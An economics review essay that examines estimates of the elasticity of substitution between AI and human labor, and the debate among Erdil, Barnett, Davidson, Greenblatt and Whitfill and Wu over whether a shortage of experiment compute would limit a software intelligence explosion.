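*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms whose work is a fixed sequence of steps. Every step is necessary, so extra output on one can't make up for less on another. AI can take over several neighboring steps while a person checks only the result of the last. One small improvement in AI may therefore change nothing at a firm, while another makes a longer chain of steps reliable enough to hand over all at once. An economist could measure a very low elasticity of substitution at that firm one year and a very high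 one the next. The paper shows that, under additional assumptions, many such firms together behave like a CES economy, even though no individual firm does.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, observed several of these levels in data from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. They matched the AI applications that companies developed to the tasks in each occupation. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure reduced its share of employment within the firm by about 14.5 percent over five years. But when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could spend their time on the others. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised the occupation's share by about 7.5 percent.

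Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. When Hampole and colleagues included the growth of adopting firms, the share of total employment in these highly exposed occupations rose slightly. AI would appear to replace people easily in data on tasks alone, but might not appear to replace them at all in data on total employment.

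### Evidence from 2026

Most of the recent evidence doesn't cover both prices and quantities of AI labor, so it can't give a value for σ.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) comes closest. It uses records of what companies spent through Ramp, the expense-management firm where Stevens works. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of the companies' total spending that went to online freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. At the companies that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar decrease in freelance spending came with a three-cent increase in AI spending. In the group that had relied on them next most, the increase was 30 cents.

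The three cents is a ratio of spending changes, not an elasticity. It suggests AI was a very cheap replacement for some freelance work, but it doesn't measure how much more work companies would hand over to AI if the price fell further. Freelance tasks are also unusually easy to automate, and Stevens warns that replacement within firms doesn't imply that AI will replace labor in aggregate. AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the new AI spending must have come from somewhere else.

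Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated companies' exposure to AI agents, which carry out multistep work with software tools. They based each estimate on how the company's share price moved with weekly growth in agent use. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.11 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, in September 2025, growth was 4.73 percent lower. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages didn't fall.

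These comparisons are between companies, so they can't show whether total hiring fell. Payroll data are better for that. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no widespread job displacement across the US economy through June 2026. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers.

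Surveys also suggest that AI is replacing some human labor but has had little effect on employment. In August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five US workers said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 66 percent of firms use AI to augment tasks, while only 2 percent report cutting employment. Executives surveyed by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Even the output gain in Barnett's pessimistic case is more than 50 times larger, but that case assumes that AI can do all remote work, which the executives presumably don't expect within three years.

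### Estimates that may describe a few AI producers

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.54 between capital and labor and 0.39 between software and all other inputs, using data from nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019. With a σ of 0.54 and a remote share of 34 percent, Barnett's function would limit output to 1.6 times its starting level, before anyone changes occupation. But that σ is for substitution between capital and labor, not between remote and non-remote work, and it comes from years when software could do far less than it can now.

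The estimates also mix substitution within tasks with substitution between tasks, and Bontadini and colleagues can't separate the two without data on individual tasks. They note that their estimates can't reflect future changes in how firms combine tasks, which could push elasticities above 1.

They also warn that a few AI producers may dominate aggregate statistics. In the United States, the share of income going to digital capital has risen, but much of the rise was in the software-producing industries, and the increase elsewhere was modest. If σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises as capital gets cheaper, so a rising aggregate share can look like evidence that machines are replacing people across the economy even when the rise is concentrated in a few industries.

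An economist who estimated σ from the national totals could therefore mistake how software companies replace programmers for how hospitals or shops replace their staff. Bontadini and colleagues left the information and communication industry out of their own estimates partly for this reason. Official statistics also count many cloud subscriptions as running costs instead of capital and miss improvements in AI's quality. Bontadini and colleagues expect both problems to push estimated elasticities in the other direction, making them too low.

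So the evidence is compatible with low substitution across the economy and high substitution in particular tasks. It doesn't show what σ would be if AI could do all remote work.

### Output, wages and AI research

Output and wages depend heavily on this σ, which we don't know. In Barnett's function, the wage of non-remote workers is proportional to (Y/N)^(1/σ), and the wage of remote workers to (Y/R)^(1/σ). Suppose remote labor grows a thousandfold and nobody changes occupation. With a σ of 10, output rises about 300-fold, but non-remote wages rise by only 77 percent and remote wages fall by 11 percent. With a σ of 0.5, output rises by only half, but non-remote wages more than double. Remote wages fall almost to zero, so remote workers would have a strong reason to change jobs.

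Barnett's function leaves out physical capital, such as buildings and equipment. Wabenga Yango includes it, and in his model AI raises wages if σ between labor and AI is below 1/α, where α is now the weight on physical capital. More AI labor raises the value of human labor by making it relatively scarce, but it also lowers wages by spreading the existing buildings and equipment across more workers. If α is one third, the threshold is 3, which is above Barnett's 0.5 but below his 4 and 10. If firms add physical capital in proportion to output, the downward effect on wages disappears and wages rise for any finite σ.

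But we can't use this σ to predict whether compute will hold back AI research. AI research is mostly remote work, and digital workers might do nearly all of it. Their progress would then depend on the elasticity between labor and compute, and Barnett's function doesn't include experiment compute. If that elasticity is 0.7 and the weights are equal, research could reach at most five times today's pace, whether σ in the wider economy is 0.5 or 10.

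A low σ in the economy wouldn't necessarily slow AI research either. A shortage of bricklayers or nurses could limit total output while software kept improving on existing chips. Barnett leaves automated AI research out of his calculation but mentions it as a possible source of additional growth. He and Ege Erdil discuss it in a separate essay.

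## A manufacturing estimate applied to AI research: Erdil and Barnett, and Davidson's reply

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will do more for the economy by taking over ordinary work than by taking over research. Part of their case is that automating AI research alone probably won't cause a software intelligence explosion, which they call a "software-only singularity".

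### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI had earlier concluded that a software-only singularity was about as likely as not if research effort was the only input to progress. Erdil and Barnett think this assumption is most likely wrong. If research labor and experiments are complements, a company can improve its software only so much before it needs more chips. How much depends on the labor–compute elasticity, and they know of no good estimate of it. (Whitfill and Wu published estimates for AI companies a few months later.)

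Erdil and Barnett turn to parts of the economy that economists have measured, such as US manufacturing, where they put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. They say an elasticity this low in AI research would stop any software-only singularity before software became even ten times as efficient.

Erdil and Barnett openly take an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7, estimated for workers and machines in factories, and apply it to researchers and experiments at AI companies. They call their evidence low-quality, accept that σ in AI research could be 1 or higher, and conclude only that a software-only singularity is unlikely, so they are using 0.7 as a weak prior. They are less cautious about what 0.7 would imply, and they don't show how they derived a limit of less than tenfold from it.

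Erdil and Barnett also point out that, among the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest improvement in software, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't show how well researchers could manage without them. A field that attracts a lot of money will also tend to both hire more researchers and buy more chips, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them.

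Erdil and Barnett's other evidence is that software libraries, laboratory equipment and language models have taken over parts of researchers' work without dramatically accelerating science. They think this is because research tasks are fairly strong complements. But that explanation concerns the elasticity between tasks, and they say it isn't direct evidence about the elasticity between research labor as a whole and experiments. The difference matters because full automation would remove a bottleneck in the remaining human tasks but not a bottleneck in chips. Their observation also dates from early 2025, before the hundredfold growth in coding inference that OpenAI reported in 2026.

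### Why 0.7 is compatible with explosive economic growth

Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of compute to hold back AI research, but they also think broad automation could make the economy grow at least ten times faster than today. These views are consistent because a software-only singularity is limited to existing chips, while an economy full of AI workers can build more chip factories and power plants. Experiment compute can then grow along with research labor, and when both grow, an elasticity of 0.7 does not cap output, as in the earlier example of equipment and AI workers.

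Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1 percent increase in labor raises US output by about 0.6 percent, around five times as much as a 1 percent increase in research and development (R&D). At those rates, doubling labor would raise output by about 52 percent, and doubling R&D would raise it by about 9 percent. They also estimate that public and private R&D accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9 percent annual growth in US labor productivity since 1988. The rest comes from sources such as investment in equipment, better management and learning on the job. They expect growth to accelerate because a much larger economy could invest more in all of these.

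These figures describe research done mostly by people, at roughly its present scale, so they are a poor guide to what a thousandfold increase in research would do. But the case for explosive growth depends instead on AI being able to do nearly all work, including the physical work of making chips.

### How Oberfield and Raval measured the elasticity

The 0.7 comes from the working paper *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, in which Oberfield and Raval (2014) found that the elasticity for US manufacturing had been stable at about that level since 1970. The journal version (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), which has the same title, gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7.

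Estimating σ from national data is hard because wages and technology change together. If factories buy more machines per worker while wages are rising, the cause may be the higher wages or better machines. Oberfield and Raval cite a 1978 proof that data on inputs, output and prices over time can't separate the two explanations without further assumptions.

They therefore compared factories in different parts of the United States in the same year, using a census of more than 180,000 plants. Wages differ from place to place, but a machine costs about the same everywhere. If σ is 0.5, a plant in an area where wages are 10 percent higher should have about 5 percent more capital per worker. The estimates of σ for individual plants were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. Local wage differences tend to last for decades, so these figures describe how plants respond once they have had time to change their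 equipment.

High wages might result from unusual local technology, which would bias the estimates. To check, Oberfield and Raval looked at wage differences with other causes, such as people accepting lower wages to live in places with a pleasant climate. The estimates were similar, between about 0.3 and 0.6.

Customers also respond to wages. When wages rise, goods from plants that use a lot of labor become more expensive, and customers buy more from plants that use more machinery. The elasticity for an industry is therefore a weighted average of substitution within plants and switching between them, like the one in the example of the accounting and bricklaying firms. For a typical industry in 1987, it is roughly:

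σ = 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68

The weight on switching is only 0.1 because plants in the same industry use fairly similar mixes of capital and labor. Allowing for shifts between industries raises the elasticity for all of manufacturing to 0.72. By 2007 it had fallen to 0.54.

With equal weights, a σ of 0.54 would limit AI research to 2.3 times its current pace, compared with 5.0 for a σ of 0.7. When Oberfield and Raval allowed for plants opening and closing, the range was lower still, with averages from 0.35 to 0.65. If US manufacturing is a guide to AI research, the bottleneck would therefore be tighter than Erdil and Barnett expected. But the working paper also found a substantially higher elasticity in less-developed countries, so the value varies even within manufacturing.

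### The range from 0.45 to 0.87

Erdil and Barnett could have cited a broader survey. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. Knoblach and colleagues estimated a long-run elasticity of between 0.45 and 0.87 for the whole US economy, the range that Erdil and Besiroglu used, and rejected a value of 1 throughout their analysis.

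The same range came up in an online discussion of Forethought's report on automated AI research, where one participant clarified that 0.45 to 0.87 was an estimate of σ, not ρ. Confusing the two would reverse the conclusion. Suppose research labor grows a thousandfold while experiment compute stays fixed, with equal weights. If σ is between 0.45 and 0.87, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8 to 13, and there is a ceiling on the speedup however much labor grows. Misreading the range as values of ρ would put σ between 1.8 and 7.7, giving a speedup of about 240 to 450 times and no ceiling. A reader could not spot the mistake from the range alone, since both σ and ρ can lie between 0 and 1.

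Estimates from individual studies vary much more than this range suggests. Oberfield and Raval list estimates from 0.5 to 1.6, including one of 1.25 based on differences in the price of capital between countries. If Erdil and Barnett had used 1.25, they would have found no ceiling. Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how researchers model technological change. Jones (2003) writes in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* that studies that ignore technological change are often biased toward 1.

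### Limits on speed and limits on amount

Tom Davidson replied to Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. He reconstructed their argument using a CES function with equal weights and a fixed stock of compute, and calculated the maximum pace of software progress if research labor were unlimited. The table gives his maximums, along with the pace the same function implies for two finite increases in labor, all as multiples of today's pace.

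| ρ | σ | 1,000 times the labor | A million times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Davidson says he isn't sure how Erdil and Barnett got their figure of less than an order of magnitude. His ceilings limit how fast software improves, while their figure limits how much it improves before the singularity fizzles out. A low limit on speed doesn't imply a limit on the amount, because software keeps improving after research reaches its top speed.

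One way to recover their claim is to take "fizzle out" to mean that progress stops accelerating. Suppose AI does all the cognitive work, so that research labor grows in proportion to software efficiency A. If the inputs start with equal weights, labor's share of the contribution to research is A^ρ/(1 + A^ρ), which starts at one half and falls as labor becomes more plentiful. Progress accelerates only while this share times r, the returns to research, is greater than 1.

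With a σ of 0.7 and an r of 3, acceleration would stop once software was five times as efficient. It would stop before a tenfold improvement for any r below about 3.7, and if r were 2 or less, it would never start. The earlier estimates of r, 0.83 for Stockfish and 1.07 for AI efficiency, are well below 2. So Erdil and Barnett's claim is reasonable as a limit on acceleration but would be wrong as a limit on how good software could eventually become.

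Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as growth in effective training compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) of at least five orders of magnitude in under a year, without more hardware. If software efficiency now triples every year, progress would have to average about 10.5 times today's pace. With equal weights, the ceiling on the speed-up is that high only if σ is at least 0.77. An elasticity of 0.7 would therefore rule out Davidson's version of an explosion too, which explains why he devotes most of his note to arguing that σ in AI research is higher.

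### Long-run estimates

Davidson points out that most estimates of σ cover short periods, and that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers may not have enough machines for them, but in time it can reorganize.

There is good evidence that short-run estimates are too low. In *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model* (2014), Chirinko and Mallick used data on US industries and filtered out fluctuations shorter than eight years. When they included shorter fluctuations, their estimate fell by 40 to 70 percent. But their long-run estimate was only 0.40, which, with equal weights, would limit research to 1.6 times its current pace.

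The estimates Davidson argues against are already long-run. He quotes a range for ρ of −1.2 to −0.15, which he says somebody told him. It appears to come from Knoblach and colleagues, whose range is for the long run. Oberfield and Raval's figure comes from wage differences that last for decades.

Davidson relies more on a theory by Jones, in which σ is below 1 in the short run and exactly 1 in the long run. A production technique works well only with a particular mix of inputs. If the mix changes, output suffers until someone discovers a technique that suits the new mix. Jones derives the long-run value, rather than measuring it directly, by assuming that the quality of new techniques follows a Pareto distribution, in which doubling the required quality always rules out the same proportion of ideas. He wanted this result because standard growth theory needs a σ of 1 to explain why growth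 has been steady while equipment has become much cheaper.

Oberfield and Raval reach a weaker conclusion. If inventors respond to high wages by developing technology suited to those wages, the long-run elasticity lies between the measured value and 1.

Davidson suggests that millions of fast-thinking AIs could reorganize AI research in days or weeks instead of years. That seems plausible for work that is mainly thinking and coding. But a new research method also needs testing, and if the tests use experiment compute, the shortage of chips would slow the reorganization too.

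Even a σ of 1 might not be enough for an explosion, because at that value the outcome also depends on the weight on compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts this weight at about two thirds, which reduces the effective returns to research to about a third of what they would otherwise be, leaving them below 1.

Davidson also mentions an extreme example, which he thinks came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Unlimited AI researchers could do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so labor could replace compute completely. Davidson agrees that this isn't practical. AI researchers run on chips, and running the experiment directly would take far fewer of them.

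### Extrapolation over several orders of magnitude

According to Davidson, studies of σ often use data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. A software intelligence explosion would multiply research labor by thousands or more while compute stayed fixed. Economists have never tested the CES function over such a range, and he thinks it is popular more because its mathematics is convenient than because evidence supports it.

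Oberfield and Raval's method supports this objection. If σ for a plant is 0.5, even 50 percent higher wages raise its capital per worker by only about 22 percent. They also say they neither assume nor derive a production function for manufacturing as a whole. Their elasticity describes the response to a small change in wages or the cost of capital. To reach their conclusion, Erdil and Barnett must also assume that σ stays at 0.7 as labor becomes vastly more plentiful.

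This is a good reason to put less weight on the 0.7, but not to expect a higher value, because elasticities can fall as one input becomes more plentiful, as in the example of the two firms. A company might use up the easy ways of saving compute first. Davidson accepts that this objection and his point about long-run estimates are only background to his more direct arguments.

### Smarter researchers

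Economic estimates describe what happens when there are more workers, but AI researchers might also become smarter and think faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers imagined replacing a staff of median employees with a staff as good as the company's best. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster.

Six is more than the ceiling of 5.0 for unlimited labor at a σ of 0.7, but eight guesses are not much evidence. The ceiling is also relative to a company's current staff, which already includes its best people. A company of median employees would have less effective labor relative to its compute, so it would have more to gain from added labor.

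Smarter researchers can ease the bottleneck if they help the company learn more from each experiment. If one brilliant researcher only does the work of ten ordinary ones, the ceiling stays the same, because it already allows for unlimited labor. But if the brilliant researcher also chooses better experiments, and the company learns twice as much from each one, the effect is the same as doubling its experiment compute, and the ceiling doubles from 5 to 10.

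Davidson treats intelligence as a reason to raise ρ. It would be clearer to say that intelligence can increase the effective supply of the scarce input. We can't infer the size of that increase from the number of extra researchers or from an elasticity estimated in manufacturing, where hiring smarter workers has less effect on how much a machine produces.

### Experiments that need less compute

Davidson argues that the real bottleneck is the number of experiments, and that better algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output whatever σ is. The condition for an explosion is then r > 1, the same as it would be if experiments were not an input.

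This would strengthen the case for an explosion more than any plausible correction to σ would, but only if efficiency gains increase the number of useful experiments as fast as they increase the number of AI researchers. Suppose instead that doubling efficiency multiplies the number of useful experiments by only the square root of 2, an increase of about 41 percent. If σ is below 1, experiments gradually become the scarcer input, and research output eventually grows in proportion to them. An explosion would then require r to exceed 2.

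A skeptic could reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs. As algorithms improve, companies train more capable models instead of smaller ones, so their experiments can't shrink either. Davidson defines a near-frontier experiment as one that uses, for example, 1 percent of a company's compute. By this definition, the number of experiments a company can run is fixed, however efficient its software becomes.

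Davidson replies that researchers might learn what they need from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the company's compute. He also notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

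Growth in research labor over the same period weakens the historical argument. Davidson guesses that effective research labor, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality, grew about tenfold. If it did, and the number of near-frontier experiments halved, research output would still have risen by 42 percent with a σ of 0.7 and equal initial weights. A commenter on Forethought's note also questioned whether the number of these experiments had fallen within each company. A company that spends 100 times as much on each model could still use half of its training compute for 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale. Davidson thinks training runs have grown faster than companies' total compute, but he isn't confident.

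### Implausibly low ceilings

Davidson estimates ρ by asking how fast research could go with unlimited help from superintelligent AI. He finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With equal weights, ceilings of about 10 and 30 correspond to ρ values of −0.3 and −0.2. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, or a σ between 0.83 and 1. Nearly all the economic estimates he considers are below this range.

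Davidson bases these judgments on conversations with AI researchers and on what abundant research labor could do. It could optimize every part of the software, design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has fewer such options, so it makes sense that manufacturing would have a lower elasticity.

Davidson reasons directly about AI research, which is an advantage over borrowing a number from factories. But his range for ρ translates his intuition about speed and doesn't independently support it. The range also depends on the weights. If the weight on compute is two thirds instead of one half, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12, and a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of only 7.6, which Davidson would consider implausible. He acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling, and he thinks this position deserves more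 study.

### Several routes to progress

Davidson also thinks AI research may have several routes to progress, only one of which has to succeed, so a shortage of compute on one route needn't hold back the others. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, build better tools around existing models, or have models generate data for their successors. If each route has its own elasticity, a company with abundant labor will choose the one that a shortage of compute slows least.

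The gain depends on how much progress researchers can make without experiments. Suppose 95 percent of today's progress comes from work that needs experiments, with a σ of 0.7, and 5 percent comes from work that doesn't. With 1,000 times as much labor on both, the work that needs experiments contributes 4.3 times today's total pace. The other work adds 50 times today's total pace if it scales in proportion to labor. It adds only 1.6 times that pace if it scales with the square root of labor, because researchers duplicate each other's work or run out of good ideas.

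So even a small route around the bottleneck could matter enormously, if its returns don't diminish steeply. Some of Davidson's candidates may not avoid the bottleneck completely. For example, generating data takes inference compute, and researchers have to train a model on it to find out whether it is any good.

### Greenblatt's objection about starting conditions

In a comment on Forethought's note, Greenblatt objected to both sides' use of the CES function. He asked readers to imagine a world with today's compute and only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in that world could assume a ρ of about −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times faster. That conclusion is absurd, because ordinary AI companies already progress far more than four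 times faster than Bob would.

Davidson answered that the calculation assumes neither input is already a severe bottleneck. AI companies pay researchers high salaries, and those researchers ask for more compute, so both inputs must be valuable today. In Bob's world, more compute would be worth almost nothing, and equal weights would be wrong.

The arithmetic supports Davidson on this point. Suppose labor and compute have equal weights today, and today's companies have 10,000 times as much effective labor as Bob. With a σ of 0.7, Bob's research proceeds at about one two-thousandth of today's pace. The weight on compute is only 2 percent at his starting point, so unlimited labor would speed up his research about 10,000-fold, to the same 5.0 times today's pace. The function gives an absurd answer only if we apply today's weights to Bob's starting point.

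But Greenblatt also made a historical argument that this doesn't answer. By his estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet appeared, while human research labor has grown by three or four. If the inputs were strong complements, it would be an astonishing coincidence for them to be in balance now. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, which seems clearly false.

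With a σ of 0.7 and equal shares today, these growth rates would mean that compute accounted for about 98 percent of research spending in 2012. That is hard to believe, since AlexNet's three creators trained it on two gaming graphics cards. The low elasticity could still be right if better tools have let effective labor keep up with compute, but those tools would have had to make each researcher thousands of times more productive.

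Davidson found the historical argument against the simple CES function "pretty compelling", and it moved him further toward a ρ above −0.2. He thinks the argument is weaker if the second input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has stayed roughly constant or fallen slightly. If effective labor has grown tenfold, a σ of 0.7 would imply that experiments' share of research spending rose from half to 73 percent, which is believable. Companies would also need to buy much more compute just to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments.

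Greenblatt's last example is a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guesses that it might make progress ten times more slowly. If so, he argues, a company whose staff think ten times faster and are all as good as today's best should progress perhaps ten times faster or more, since it would be surprising if the returns to better researchers stopped at the current human level. Davidson thinks this is probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version too, though a skeptic could still insist that today's companies happen to be close to the point where experiments become the main constraint.

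### How far apart the two sides are

Davidson concludes that, for a ρ between −0.2 and 0, a compute shortage is unlikely to block a software intelligence explosion early on but could well do so later. The table of ceilings shows why, since the speeds at the two ends of his range differ by a factor of about 3 after a thousandfold increase in research labor and about 40 after a millionfold increase.

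The lower end of the range would still make very fast progress difficult. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also from Forethought, estimates that overall AI progress could average more than 10 times its recent pace over a year but would not reach 30 times without a major paradigm shift. A tenfold overall speedup would require software to improve about 20 times as fast as it does now. With equal weights, that would take 400 times as much research labor if ρ is 0, and about 100,000 times as much if ρ is −0.2.

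Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40 percent. He later explained that he meant an explosion at any time, though he was picturing the period around the full automation of AI research. His range is much higher than a σ of 0.7 would justify. But all of it is below 50 percent, and Erdil and Barnett say only that an explosion is unlikely. Davidson says it is hard to know whether he disagrees with their conclusion.

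## Research labor and experiment compute: Whitfill and Wu's estimates from four AI companies

Erdil, Barnett and Davidson argued about the labor–compute elasticity without an estimate based on data from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu produced one in 2025, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their estimate of the elasticity, σ, was 2.58 when they measured experiments by the computing power used, which means research labor could easily replace compute. It fell to −0.10 when they counted only experiments close in size to the largest models, which means labor could hardly replace experiments at all. The manufacturing figure of 0.7 lies between these two estimates.

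### Why the explosion conditions differ

Whitfill and Wu put a CES function inside the law of motion for ideas:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of AI algorithms, K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labor, and F is the CES function that turns K and L into research effort. The exponent φ equals 1 − β, where β comes from the earlier version of this law, so ideas get harder to find when φ is below 1. Once AI can do everything a researcher does, L is the number of human researchers plus a number of AI researchers proportional to A. The model holds everything else fixed, including the stock of chips. An explosion therefore requires the growth rate of A to keep rising as A rises.

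If σ is above 1, AI researchers can produce research effort almost by themselves. Effort eventually grows in proportion to A, so r only has to exceed 1, the same condition that would apply if experiments weren't an input.

If σ is 1, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effort by only 2^(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on compute, so r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ). If σ is below 1, effort approaches a ceiling and stops contributing to acceleration, so the growth rate can keep rising only if ideas get easier to find.

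Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.8 and the weights are equal. Once there are many AI researchers, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23 percent if σ is above 1, but lowers it by 7 percent if σ is 1 and by 29 percent if σ is below 1.

### From budgets to an elasticity

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that each company buys its research effort as cheaply as possible. Let w be the wage of an employee, H the number of employees and p the price of a unit of compute. The last dollar spent on each input then adds the same amount of research effort, which for a CES function means:

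[γ/(1 − γ)] × (K/H)^(−1/σ) = p/w

Solving for K/H and taking logarithms gives:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + σ × ln[γ/(1 − γ)]

The last term is a constant, so if we plot the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of the wage relative to the price of compute, the slope is σ. When compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with a σ of 0.7 uses five times as much compute per employee, and one with a σ of 2.58 uses 380 times as much.

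Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant, which removes permanent differences between companies. The slope therefore comes mostly from how each company changed over time.

This is a weakness, because wages, chips and research methods changed at the same time. Companies may have bought more compute per employee because it got cheaper, or because they learned that larger models work better. If they would have bought much of that extra compute even without the price drop, the estimate of 2.58 is too high. Oberfield and Raval avoided this problem in manufacturing by comparing factories in the same year, but four AI companies are too few for the same comparison.

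The assumption that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and compute may also fail. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. If so, Anthropic should spend about 2.4 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The closest available figures are for OpenAI, which reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. One possible reason for the gap is that a company can't hire good researchers as fast as it would like, so it buys more compute than the formula predicts.

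### How the data were put together

The estimates use 27 observations, each for one company in one year. (The periods listed for the four companies add up to only 25.) Few of the numbers are direct measurements:

| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | PitchBook, a financial data company | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
| Wages | Financial statements for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job postings, salary websites and news | Where only salaries are known, they are 40 percent of total pay |
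| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices for chips | Guesses about which chips each company used |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models | If a company released no major model, the figure is the same as the year before |
| Experiment compute | One third of training compute | The ratio is the same for every company and year |

Whitfill and Wu call the figures for experiment compute the coarsest of all. The one-third ratio comes from a news report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the $1 billion was only part of the cost, because OpenAI spread the full cost over several years, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how OpenAI separates research from training.

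The ratio also looks far too low for the way Whitfill and Wu use it. They apply it to the compute that went into released models, which accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. So these three companies spent three to nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs, while the ratio implies a third as much.

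This kind of error doesn't necessarily change σ. If experiment compute was always nine times training compute instead of one third, every point on the plot moves up by the same amount and the slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the ratio changed over time along with prices. Nobody has published enough data to check, though the differences between these three companies suggest that the ratio isn't fixed across AI research.

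### Raw compute and near-frontier experiments

Whitfill and Wu's second approach allows for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments. They replace K in the CES function with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × (experiment compute)/(training compute)

Here x is how many times smaller an experiment can be than the model it is meant to improve. If researchers can learn what they need at a thousandth of full scale, x is 1,000.

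A company can have a high elasticity for raw compute and a low one for near-frontier experiments. Suppose wages stay constant, compute becomes 10 times cheaper, and the company uses 100 times as much experiment compute per employee. Its σ for raw compute is 2, because 10^2 = 100. Over the same period, the compute needed for its largest model grows 1,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment now costs 100 times as much, and the company runs a tenth as many per employee. Its σ for near-frontier experiments is 0.5, because 100^0.5 = 10.

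The estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 describe different inputs, whose prices moved in opposite directions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Whether labor can replace compute depends on whether research needs a certain amount of compute or a certain number of experiments at the frontier.

The table gives Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Version | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
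|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute price adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Instrumental variable | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

When Whitfill and Wu allow for their own uncertainty about the data, the standard errors of the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42. The raw-compute estimate is still well above 1, but the estimate for 2020 onward is too imprecise to show whether research labor and compute are substitutes or complements.

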